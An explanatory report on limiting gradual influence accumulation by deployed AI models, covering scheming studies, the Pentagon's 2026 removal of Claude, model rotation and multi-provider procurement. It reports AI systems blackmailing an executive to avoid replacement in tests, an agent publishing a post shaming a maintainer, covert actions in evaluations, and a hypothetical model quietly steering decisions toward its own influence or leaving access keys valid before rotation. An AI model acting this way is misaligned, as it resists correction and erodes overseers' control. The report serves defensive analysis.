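# Countermeasures Against Gradual Influence Accumulation by Deployed AI Models

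## What gradual influence accumulation is and why it is hard to stop

Gradual influence accumulation occurs when a deployed AI model slowly gains power to shape decisions through many small steps that each look acceptable. A model is deployed once its developer has released it and people use it for real work. This report covers large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. Many now also work as agents that run code, edit files and use whatever accounts an organisation gives them. An organisation that finds such a model useful tends to give it more work and more access, which is usually just a sign that the software works well. The concern is that the extra influence may serve an end that nobody chose, with no single step bad enough to make anyone intervene.

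In a hypothetical case, a transport ministry buys one model to draft policy papers, review changes to the ministry's software, and move files between departments, for which it holds credentials (passwords and access keys). The developer also uses the model to grade practice answers while training its replacement. Most decisions in these four jobs have a right answer, and the model gets them right. In close calls, where a careful official might go either way, the model picks the option that leaves more work with the model 52 times in 100, compared with 50 for an unbiased model.

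A deployed model might recommend automated appeals in a paper on parking permits. In a code review, it might approve a change that ties two systems to its own interface, but request another round of tests on a change that would make the supplier easier to replace. It might leave an access key valid after finishing the job that needed it. When grading answers, it might score those that suggest delegating a task slightly higher than those that suggest doing it by hand. Any of these choices would pass an audit. Five years later, the staff may mostly sign what the model drafts, and nobody can say when that began.

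The ministry's records would look much the same under three explanations. The first is scheming: the model covertly pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend, while appearing to behave well. The second is that the model was sound at release but became misaligned during use, and now pursues aims that people do not intend. Its stored notes might carry a bad disposition from one task to the next, or shared memory might pass it between running copies (deployment-time spread). The third is that the model has no hidden aim and does what people ask, but people find it convenient and gradually lose influence through a long series of sensible decisions.

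These explanations matter because each defeats a different check. A scheming model may behave well when someone tests it. Tests before release cannot catch a model that changes afterwards. If the model has no hidden aim, even the most thorough search of it will find nothing, because the problem lies in the arrangements around the model.

### Where the idea comes from

Christiano (2019) made the best-known argument for the scheming route in *What failure looks like*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers train models by searching through many candidate policies, or ways of behaving, and keeping those that score well. Christiano argued that some candidates might seek influence, and that these would also score well because good performance is a good way to get influence. Developers therefore cannot use the score to tell them apart from candidates that just do the job.

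Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce an influence-seeking model. One reason for worry is that influence is useful for very many goals, while the goal the developer intended is a narrow target. But training changes a model in small steps, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the model is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. Christiano found this only partly reassuring. He argued that at some later point a small push towards influence-seeking would raise the score as much as a small improvement in the model's grasp of its goal. His essay offers no experiment to support that step, and a reader who rejects it has much less reason to worry about the rest of the argument.

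In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems gradually gain influence, at first by being useful and looking innocuous, for instance by giving reasonable policy advice so that more people consult them. If overseers reward systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Overseers can suppress influence-seeking only while they can outthink the systems they oversee, which he called having an epistemic advantage. He also doubted that people would get a useful warning, because those who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one. His main ending is an abrupt cascade of automation failures from which nobody can recover. He allowed for a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find it ignored.

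*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes irreversible collapse. The pathways differ in their source (one system or many), in how damage spreads (everywhere at once or through particular clusters of institutions) and in pace. The paper's accumulative scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and eroded rights, and a cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse.

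No single model gains power in that scenario, so it is related to the ministry's problem but different. Both involve damage that stays below everyone's threshold. Kasirzadeh argues that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risk leave blind spots where risks build unnoticed, and she proposes a network of sector monitors that share data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. Her paper is weaker on when these monitors should raise the alarm. She leaves the setting of critical thresholds to other work, and she answers the objection that the accumulative view is too complex to use by calling the complexity an advantage.

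*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI could accumulate influence without a hidden aim. Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do because these systems have always needed people. People steer them openly through voting and consumer choice. Less visibly, a state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers cannot neglect them too badly. States that live on oil revenue, which the paper gives as an example, can listen to their citizens less. If AI takes over the labour and much of the thinking, this dependence on people weakens, without any need for what the paper calls a "deliberate scheme or power-grab".

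They also expected the usual checks to fail together. A company that profits from automation can spend the profits on lobbying, and a state that taxes AI firms to support displaced workers gains economic leverage over those workers. This argument is also theoretical, but it is uncomfortable for the ministry because people could lose their influence even if every model in the chain followed its instructions faithfully.

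### The sociological objection

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticised the gradual accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for including only positive feedback, which makes a risk worse, and leaving out the negative feedback that would hold it back. The public puts up little resistance in these scenarios, whereas English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expected the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which is hard to reconcile with a disempowerment that is supposed to be global and permanent.

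The charge of one-way feedback is largely fair. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account the resistance only provokes more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one system spreads to the others, which explains why resistance might fail but does not show that it would. As forecasts for whole societies, both accounts therefore go further than their arguments support. However, Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest interrupted it, and he does not turn his mechanisms into a method for building better scenarios.

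His objection has less force against a single model inside an institution. The workers who broke looms could see what threatened them, but a 52–48 lean in close calls is hard to see and unlikely to provoke resistance. The people best placed to notice it are also the ones whose work the model makes easier. One of Jedlička's own mechanisms, lock-in, weakens his objection too. Choices become hard to reverse, often less because of technical merit than because of sunk costs, routines and the difficulty of coordinating a change. He also imagined a bloc of workers and firms who defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it. The open question between him and the gradualists is whether resistance grows faster than dependence, and there are historical examples of both.

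### What tests and incident reports show

Evidence on scheming in current models comes mostly from tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the evaluation group Apollo Research, measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases and its smaller o4-mini in 8.7 per cent. After the researchers trained both models to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before acting, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

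OpenAI was careful not to call this result a cure for scheming, though it looks like one. Such training might remove scheming or teach a model to hide it, and the two look alike from outside. The trained models had also got better at recognising tests, and when the researchers edited signs of this recognition out of a model's written reasoning, covert behaviour increased. On conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, the same training cut deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, though OpenAI scored that test differently, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

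To study what leads models to scheme, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, built 400 office-like scenarios around harmless short tasks and varied the conditions across five models, all some way behind the current frontier. Giving a model an explicit long-term goal, such as preserving itself or gaining influence, increased scheming the most. Some scheming remained when every such prompt was removed. In several models, monitoring the actions but not the reasoning increased scheming. These results are weak evidence of how common scheming is, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. Models also deceive one another. In one game in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025), every model tested chose deception over confession every time, without being prompted to.

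Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner and harder to interpret. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from X and used language models to find transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. They counted 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold. Growing use of agents over those months would also raise the count, so the increase does not prove that models became more inclined to scheme. On a severity and credibility scale with a maximum of nine, 516 of the incidents scored five, the minimum for inclusion, and none scored nine.

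The single incident that scored eight shows how different these incidents are from slow accumulation. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The post was an attempt at influence, but it was public and the episode was over in days.

None of these works documents a deployed model that built up influence over months for a hidden aim. OpenAI stated in September 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, but this statement covers only sudden change in the models of that time. The absence of a documented case is only slightly reassuring, because the methods used were unlikely to find one. Each laboratory scenario covers a single task, and users post screenshots on X of single exchanges that seem odd to them,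 while in gradual accumulation no single exchange would seem odd.

### Why checks built for sudden threats miss slow ones

Most safeguards compare a single event with a threshold. A monitor flags a forbidden command, a reviewer rejects a bad paper, or a security team looks into a strange login. The ministry's model does nothing that would trigger such a check, because its lean exists only as a pattern across many decisions. Telling a 52–48 lean from an even split takes about 4,900 close calls at the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real lean). If each of the four jobs produces 300 close calls a year, a supervisor who watches one job needs about sixteen years to see enough of them. Pooling all four jobs would cut that to about four years, but they have different supervisors, one of whom works for the developer.

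The baseline for measuring a model's influence also shifts as that influence grows. An alarm that goes off when the model's share of decisions grows by more than 5 per cent in a month would miss growth of 1 per cent a month, which more than triples the share in ten years. Comparing against a fixed starting point would help, where one exists, but Kulveit and colleagues noted that many social systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. An office has the same problem on a small scale once its staff have learned from the model's papers what a good policy paper looks like.

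Meanwhile, the model becomes harder to remove. In the first year the ministry could drop it and lose some convenience. By the fifth it would have to rebuild software, rewrite procedures and find people who remember how appeals used to work. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that limits on AI influence sacrifice value, and that the temptation to get around them grows with the value sacrificed. A warning therefore has to be far more convincing in year five than in year one before anybody acts on it.

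### A simple model of growth and removal

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show where a countermeasure could bite. It is purely an illustration, and its numbers come from no study:

Influence next month = (1 + g)(1 − r) × influence now + a

Here g is self-reinforcement, the rate at which existing influence produces more, as when a trusted adviser gets more requests for advice. r is the share of influence that people remove each month, and a is new influence that doesn't come from existing influence, such as a new assignment or access key.

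If influence starts at zero, with g at 3 per cent and r at 2 per cent, the multiplier is 1.03 × 0.98, or 1.0094, so influence grows without limit and eventually doubles about every 74 months. If r is 4 per cent instead, the multiplier is 0.9888 and influence levels off near 89a, the equivalent of 89 months of new arrivals. Influence levels off only if r is greater than g/(1 + g), which is about 2.9 per cent here.

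In practice, the two cases are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, influence is 12.6a in the growing case and 11.3a in the contained one. The figures are 80a and 44a after five years and 221a and 66a after ten, so an overseer who waits for the difference to become obvious will have waited most of a decade.

The terms also differ in how much they matter. Halving *a* halves the ceiling in the contained case, but in the growing case it only delays the same outcome, in the long run by one doubling time, or about six years. Only a lower *g* or a higher *r* can stop the growth. Removal can also be periodic. With *g* at 3 per cent, a yearly clear-out has to remove about 30 per cent of the accumulated influence to keep pace.

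Real influence is not a single quantity, and trust, access and dependence have no common unit. The value of r would also change. Jedlička's backlash would raise it as influence grows, while lock-in would lower it. With lock-in, influence in a ministry that had settled near 89a could start rising again without any change in the model. Subject to these reservations, the main proposals act on the terms as follows.

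| Countermeasure | Term it acts on |
|---|---|
| Rotation: replacing the model at set intervals, fault or no fault | Raises r, in one lump at each replacement |
| Provider diversification: dividing or duplicating work among models from developers that do not share a training process | Lowers a for each model, and lowers g because gains in one job no longer help the same model in the next |
| Limits on persistent memory, the notes and files a model writes in one task and can read in later ones | Lower g; deleting old notes also raises r |
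| Limits on standing permissions, access that outlasts its task | Lower a; automatic expiry also raises r |
| Trend audits: repeated measurement against a fixed baseline | No term directly; they estimate whether the multiplier is above 1 |
| Keeping people able to do critical work | Keeps r from falling |
| Checking how a successor model was trained | Lowers the part of g that runs through training |
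| Embedded evaluators: outside assessors working inside an AI company | No term directly; they make the checks on training harder to evade |

The entries depend on one another. Rotation raises r only if the new model does not share the old model's lean, and in the ministry's case the old model graded the new model's practice answers, which could have passed that lean on. Rotation also requires staff who can keep processing permits during the switch.

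## Replacing a model in use: the Pentagon's order to remove Claude

When a rotation came due at the transport ministry described earlier, staff would choose a replacement and test it on past cases, even if nobody had found a fault in the old model. Administrators would cancel the old model's credentials and issue new ones. Engineers would rewrite the prompts (the standing instructions a model works from) and the automated workflows, because wording that works well for one model may work badly for another. Someone would decide which of the old model's notes to keep. The two models might run side by side while staff learned what the new one gets wrong, and then the ministry would switch off the old one.

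When the model is replaced, a forgotten access key stops working, officials who had given up checking the old model's drafts have a reason to start again, and a prompt that grew over three years is reviewed. But the decisions that the old model influenced stay in force, including the automated appeals and the two systems tied to its interface. If the engineers copy the old model's notes across to save time, they also copy any bias in them.

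A version update, in which a newer model from the same developer takes over, usually resets much less than a change of developer.

| What the old model leaves | After a version update | After a change of developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's trust | Mostly carries over | Largely starts again |
| Prompts and workflows | Need small changes | Need rewriting |
| Accounts and keys | Often stay valid | End, if someone cancels them |
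| Notes and shared files | Stay | Stay, unless someone clears them |
| A lean learned in training | May pass to the new model | Less likely to pass |
| Past decisions | Stay | Stay |

Switching to another developer's model therefore works best against a model that was scheming from the start. If the bad disposition comes from stored notes, switching helps only if somebody also clears the notes. If the model has no hidden aim, switching may change very little, because people who sign whatever one model drafts can just as easily do the same with the next.

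In February 2026 the United States Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out to remove Claude, an Anthropic model that its staff relied on. This was a one-off removal after a dispute, so it is poor evidence on whether regularly replacing models limits their influence, but it is much better evidence on how hard a model is to remove.

### What the two sides disagreed about

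American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

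Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The Department held that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" (statement quoted in O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026). This is a serious point, since many people who would like both limits would still prefer a legislature to set them.

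The dispute was about contract terms, not misbehaviour by the model. In an order of 8 April, a federal appeals court said Anthropic's refusal prompted the government's action (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Outside the contract talks, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The government's lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

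Michael's complaints went beyond the contract to what training can put into a model. He objected to a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model", as Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reported, and he worried on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model", according to Fortune (2026). However, the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, so a competitor's model would raise the same worries.

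### Seven months of removal

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and made the designation formal on 3 March. It barred contractors from using Claude in their military work.

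Until shortly before the order, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order. Military analysts relied on Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. They fed this material into Claude and other models to identify possible targets, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials also often used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. An influence-seeking model would have good reason to slant such briefs, though nobody has reported that Claude did so.

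Many users did not want to lose Claude. A Reuters story carried by Air Force Times described staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. Others prepared to return to it once the dispute was over. One official described using Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, after Claude had handled those queries. Palantir faced rebuilding parts of Maven because some of Maven's workflows were built with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

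In mid-March Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, did not expect the transition to begin within a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The six-month period ended on 27 August with Claude still in use. By then the Department was working towards 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the move was complete and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

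It is unclear whether the Department met the September deadline. On 5 October it told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same answer from the Department. People familiar with the matter had told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's, unless they were describing the last tenth of the work. Either way, removal took about seven months.

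That is well short of Saunders's estimate. The Pentagon may have hurried its reviews, or putting a new model into an approved system may need less review than replacing the whole system.

Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic on classified networks, and the Pentagon has also signed contracts with Google and xAI. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. An IT contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Neither account settles which model was better, because Michael had a policy to defend and the contractor had a favourite tool.

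The October statement may not mean that every use has ended. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities," and said it was not used for supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do either, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses. In May he had called Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, a separate national security matter.

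### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under a statute that covers sabotage by an "adversary". She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that those intentions made no difference, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

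By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. The majority also cited refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. Almost any developer could count as a risk under this reasoning.

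Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but the California injunction blocks the wider measures.

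Judge Lin also noted that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose its AI vendor. Much of the litigation was about the Department calling Anthropic a threat, which is not necessary for a routine switch to a competitor.

### Replacing the software and retraining the staff

A source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models", and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says the technical change takes minutes. Staff take longer to adjust because much of what they learn over months of using a model, such as which prompts work badly and which answers need checking, doesn't apply to its replacement. Those who had built the most elaborate workflows had to relearn the most.

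Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, studies automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines. She expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition, because staff would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The case for rotation assumes that people check an unfamiliar model more carefully. Her worry weakens that case, because people who check more carefully might still look for the wrong mistakes.

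A model's connections to other software can matter as much as the model itself. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform could not run agents or access their inbox, so a better model alone would not have made up the difference.

The Pentagon faced some difficulties that a planned rotation would avoid, such as a sudden order and unwilling staff in the middle of a war. But it also had advantages, because it could order its people to comply and, according to Kahn, it used Claude more as a chatbot than as an agent acting on its own. An institution whose model had held its own accounts for five years might need longer than seven months.

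### When users want the old model back

Users' attachment to a model can delay its replacement even when no contract or security review does. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested. Some treated GPT-4o as a companion, and others had built working habits around it. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the first attempt. When it announced the retirement that January, it said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

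As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o did nothing to bring this about. Its users resisted its replacement, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen. But training probably contributed. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and traced the fault partly to a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer that trains for approval may end up with a model that people fight to keep, whether or not the model has any aims. People can also notice and resent even a version update, the milder kind of replacement, as they did with GPT-4o.

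### What auditors' experience suggests

Financial auditing has used compulsory rotation for decades, on the theory that an auditor who checks the same company for too long grows too trusting of its managers. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years but lets the firm stay, which resembles updating a model to a new version from the same developer. The European Union's rule is closer to a change of developer, since it requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states may extend this to twenty if the company puts the work out to tender.

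Research on whether rotating auditors improves audits is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studied partner rotation in China. Auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first, which suggests that a review by someone new, or the expectation of one, improves the work. Rotating whole firms looks worse, according to *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015), which examined Italy, where firm rotation had been required since 1975. Incoming firms worked 17 per cent more hours than normal, and the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later in a firm's tenure.

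This is a problem for rotating AI models, because changing developer resets the most but also resembles the costlier kind of audit rotation. A new model can read the whole file in an afternoon, which might shorten the learning period, but the staff who work with it can't read that fast. The comparison with auditors also fails in an important way, because a departing partner has a reputation to protect and knows that a successor will read the files, while a scheming model that is about to lose its position may have nothing to protect.

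### Models that resist, and models that leave too soon

Some models have acted to prevent their own replacement in tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models with access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement and knew of no such case in real use, and the models are now old. But under a rotation schedule, a model would know when it was due to be replaced, and a scheming one could use the time more quietly, by writing notes for its successor or leaving an access key valid.

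Anthropic's commitments on model deprecation, published in November 2025, are partly a response to this danger. The company promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but not to act on them. The hope is that a model has less reason to fight retirement if it won't be deleted. That may help with a model that mainly wants to continue existing, but a model that wants influence still loses that influence when people stop using the model.

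The commitments also make rotation less effective. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers and gave it a newsletter, because the model had expressed interest in continuing to share its writing. A newsletter is harmless enough, but it lets a retired model keep some influence through its readers.

Frequent replacement also makes a lean harder to prove. The ministry would need about four years of close calls from all four jobs to detect one, but yearly rotation would remove each model after a single year. The ministry could accept this, since rotation is meant to work without proof of a lean, but it might never learn which developer's models to avoid.

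### What a workable schedule would need

The faster influence grows, the shorter the interval between replacements has to be. At the growth rate in the earlier illustration, a yearly replacement would have to remove 30 per cent of the accumulated influence to offset the growth, while one every five years would have to remove about 83 per cent. Developers already release new versions often without a rule requiring it, so the schedule should set when to switch to a different developer. No study has established the right interval for AI models, but three years for most jobs and less for the most sensitive ones would be a defensible guess.

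The replacement has to pass its security review before the institution removes the old model. If certification takes 12 to 18 months, an institution that starts looking for a replacement on the day of the change will either miss its deadline or cut the review short. Michael himself called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute, which supports buying from several providers.

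The contract should allow replacement without a finding of fault and require the supplier to help with the handover, as Amodei offered to do. The institution also needs a current register of every key, prompt, workflow and store of notes that the model uses or has written. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to report their reliance on Anthropic only after it had decided to remove Claude. With a register, the institution can reduce the model's access in stages before the final date, so that a model with information about its removal can do less before then.

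Each time a model is replaced, a person and the new model should independently decide a sample of the old model's close calls again. The audit research gives some reason to expect this to find errors, and it is the only step here that applies to decisions already in force. Replacing the model in one job at a time would limit how much staff have to relearn at once. Between models, staff should do some of the work without any AI, to find out whether they still can. The Pentagon official who described colleagues going back to Excel thought it wasteful, but those colleagues could at least still do the work that way.

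## Splitting critical work among providers: the multi-provider procurement proposal

An institution can also limit a model's influence by dividing work among models from different developers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers.

### A safeguard against human conspirators

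Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were mainly worried about people using AI to seize power. A coup has always needed human supporters, and soldiers can refuse to take part. A small group that controlled AI systems far more capable than today's might no longer need soldiers. For example, the group could give a company's models a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to advance the group's interests, and wait for the armed forces to buy them.

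If the armed forces buy AI from several companies, a conspirator inside one of them can reach only part of the force. The proposal also covers the AI that contractors use to design military systems, because ten contractors who all rely on the same developer's models still have a single point of failure.

It is hard to say how small a provider's share must be to be safe. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, so a quarter of an automated army could be more than enough. An appendix therefore recommends a balance in which subverting one provider would not be enough for a coup. The number of contracts is also a poor guide to how many providers people actually rely on. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, officers can choose among several AI advisers, but most use the same one because it is the best.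 The plotters hack it and mislead nearly everyone at once.

Much of this also applies to a model that acts for itself, since a cap on its share of the work limits it whatever its aim. But it is harder to assume that models from different providers would fail independently. Conspirators trying to subvert four rival companies would need accomplices in each, and any of them might talk. Four developers who train on similar data with similar methods could all produce the same misaligned disposition without any contact. In the blackmail test described earlier, an Anthropic model and a Google model tied for the worst result.

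Diversification does little if the model has no hidden aim and people are simply handing over their work. A ministry that cannot function without AI is just as dependent on it when the models come from four companies instead of one.

### Dividing, checking and standing by

The transport ministry could use several providers in three ways, and each limits a different harm.

The ministry could limit any one model's influence by giving policy papers to one developer's model, code review to another's and file transfers to a third's. The model that reviews code could then no longer benefit from writing favourable policy papers, so its influence would reinforce itself more slowly. In the earlier illustration, where people remove 2 per cent of the model's influence each month, its influence stops growing if self-reinforcement falls from 3 per cent to about 2. Dividing the work would be enough to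 achieve this if a third of the reinforcement came from one job helping another, though nobody has measured that share. Each model would still do its own job unchecked. The ministry also could not reassign the model's fourth job, grading practice answers for its successor, because that work belongs to the developer.

The ministry could instead have one developer's model check another's, or put the same question to several models and take a vote. This limits bad individual outputs, such as a hidden flaw in a program. It works less well against a slight bias that can't be seen in any single output.

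A better test for a lean is to have two models decide the same close calls without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they disagree on 10 per cent of the calls and only one of them leans. A 52–48 lean then shows up as a 60–40 split among the disagreements. Detecting it takes about 1,940 close calls instead of 4,900, which for a single job means six and a half years instead of sixteen. The test is still slow, doubles the cost of the model's work, and finds nothing if both models lean the same way.

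The third option is to keep a second provider ready to take over. This limits lock-in, which slowed the Pentagon's removal of Claude. A standby provider does not help detect growing influence, but it makes a warning easier to act on. It should always do some live work, perhaps a tenth of the total, because staff cannot learn a model's weaknesses without using it.

### Four providers and a shared cause

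Suppose a government uses four providers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning its models have a hidden aim. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one provider is compromised is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. The chance that all four are compromised is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in data they all use, has a 5 per cent chance of compromising all four providers. If it doesn't, each provider has a separate chance of about 5.3 per cent of being compromised, which keeps its total at 10 per cent.

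| Outcome | One provider | Four, independent | Four, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised | 10% | 34% | 23% |
| At least three compromised | Not applicable | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| All compromised | 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The shared cause makes total failure 500 times as likely but lowers the chance of finding at least one compromised provider. A government that inspected its suppliers one by one could find fewer problems and wrongly conclude that it was safer.

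In every column, compromised providers do a tenth of the work on average. Diversification therefore reduces expected harm only if a model that holds all four jobs can do more than four times as much harm as a model that holds one. This is probably true of coups, because they need a minimum of force. It is true of gradual influence to the extent that influence gained in one job helps the model gain more in the next.

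The same numbers apply when one provider's model does the work and another's reviews it. The chance that both are compromised is 1 per cent if compromises are independent and 5.3 per cent with the shared cause. Adding a reviewer from a third company lowers the second figure only to 5.0 per cent, so beyond two providers, money is better spent on finding out what the providers have in common.

### Separate programmers who made the same mistakes

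Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978. The method assumes that separate teams make different mistakes.

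In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each version had passed the required 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

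Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. At those failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

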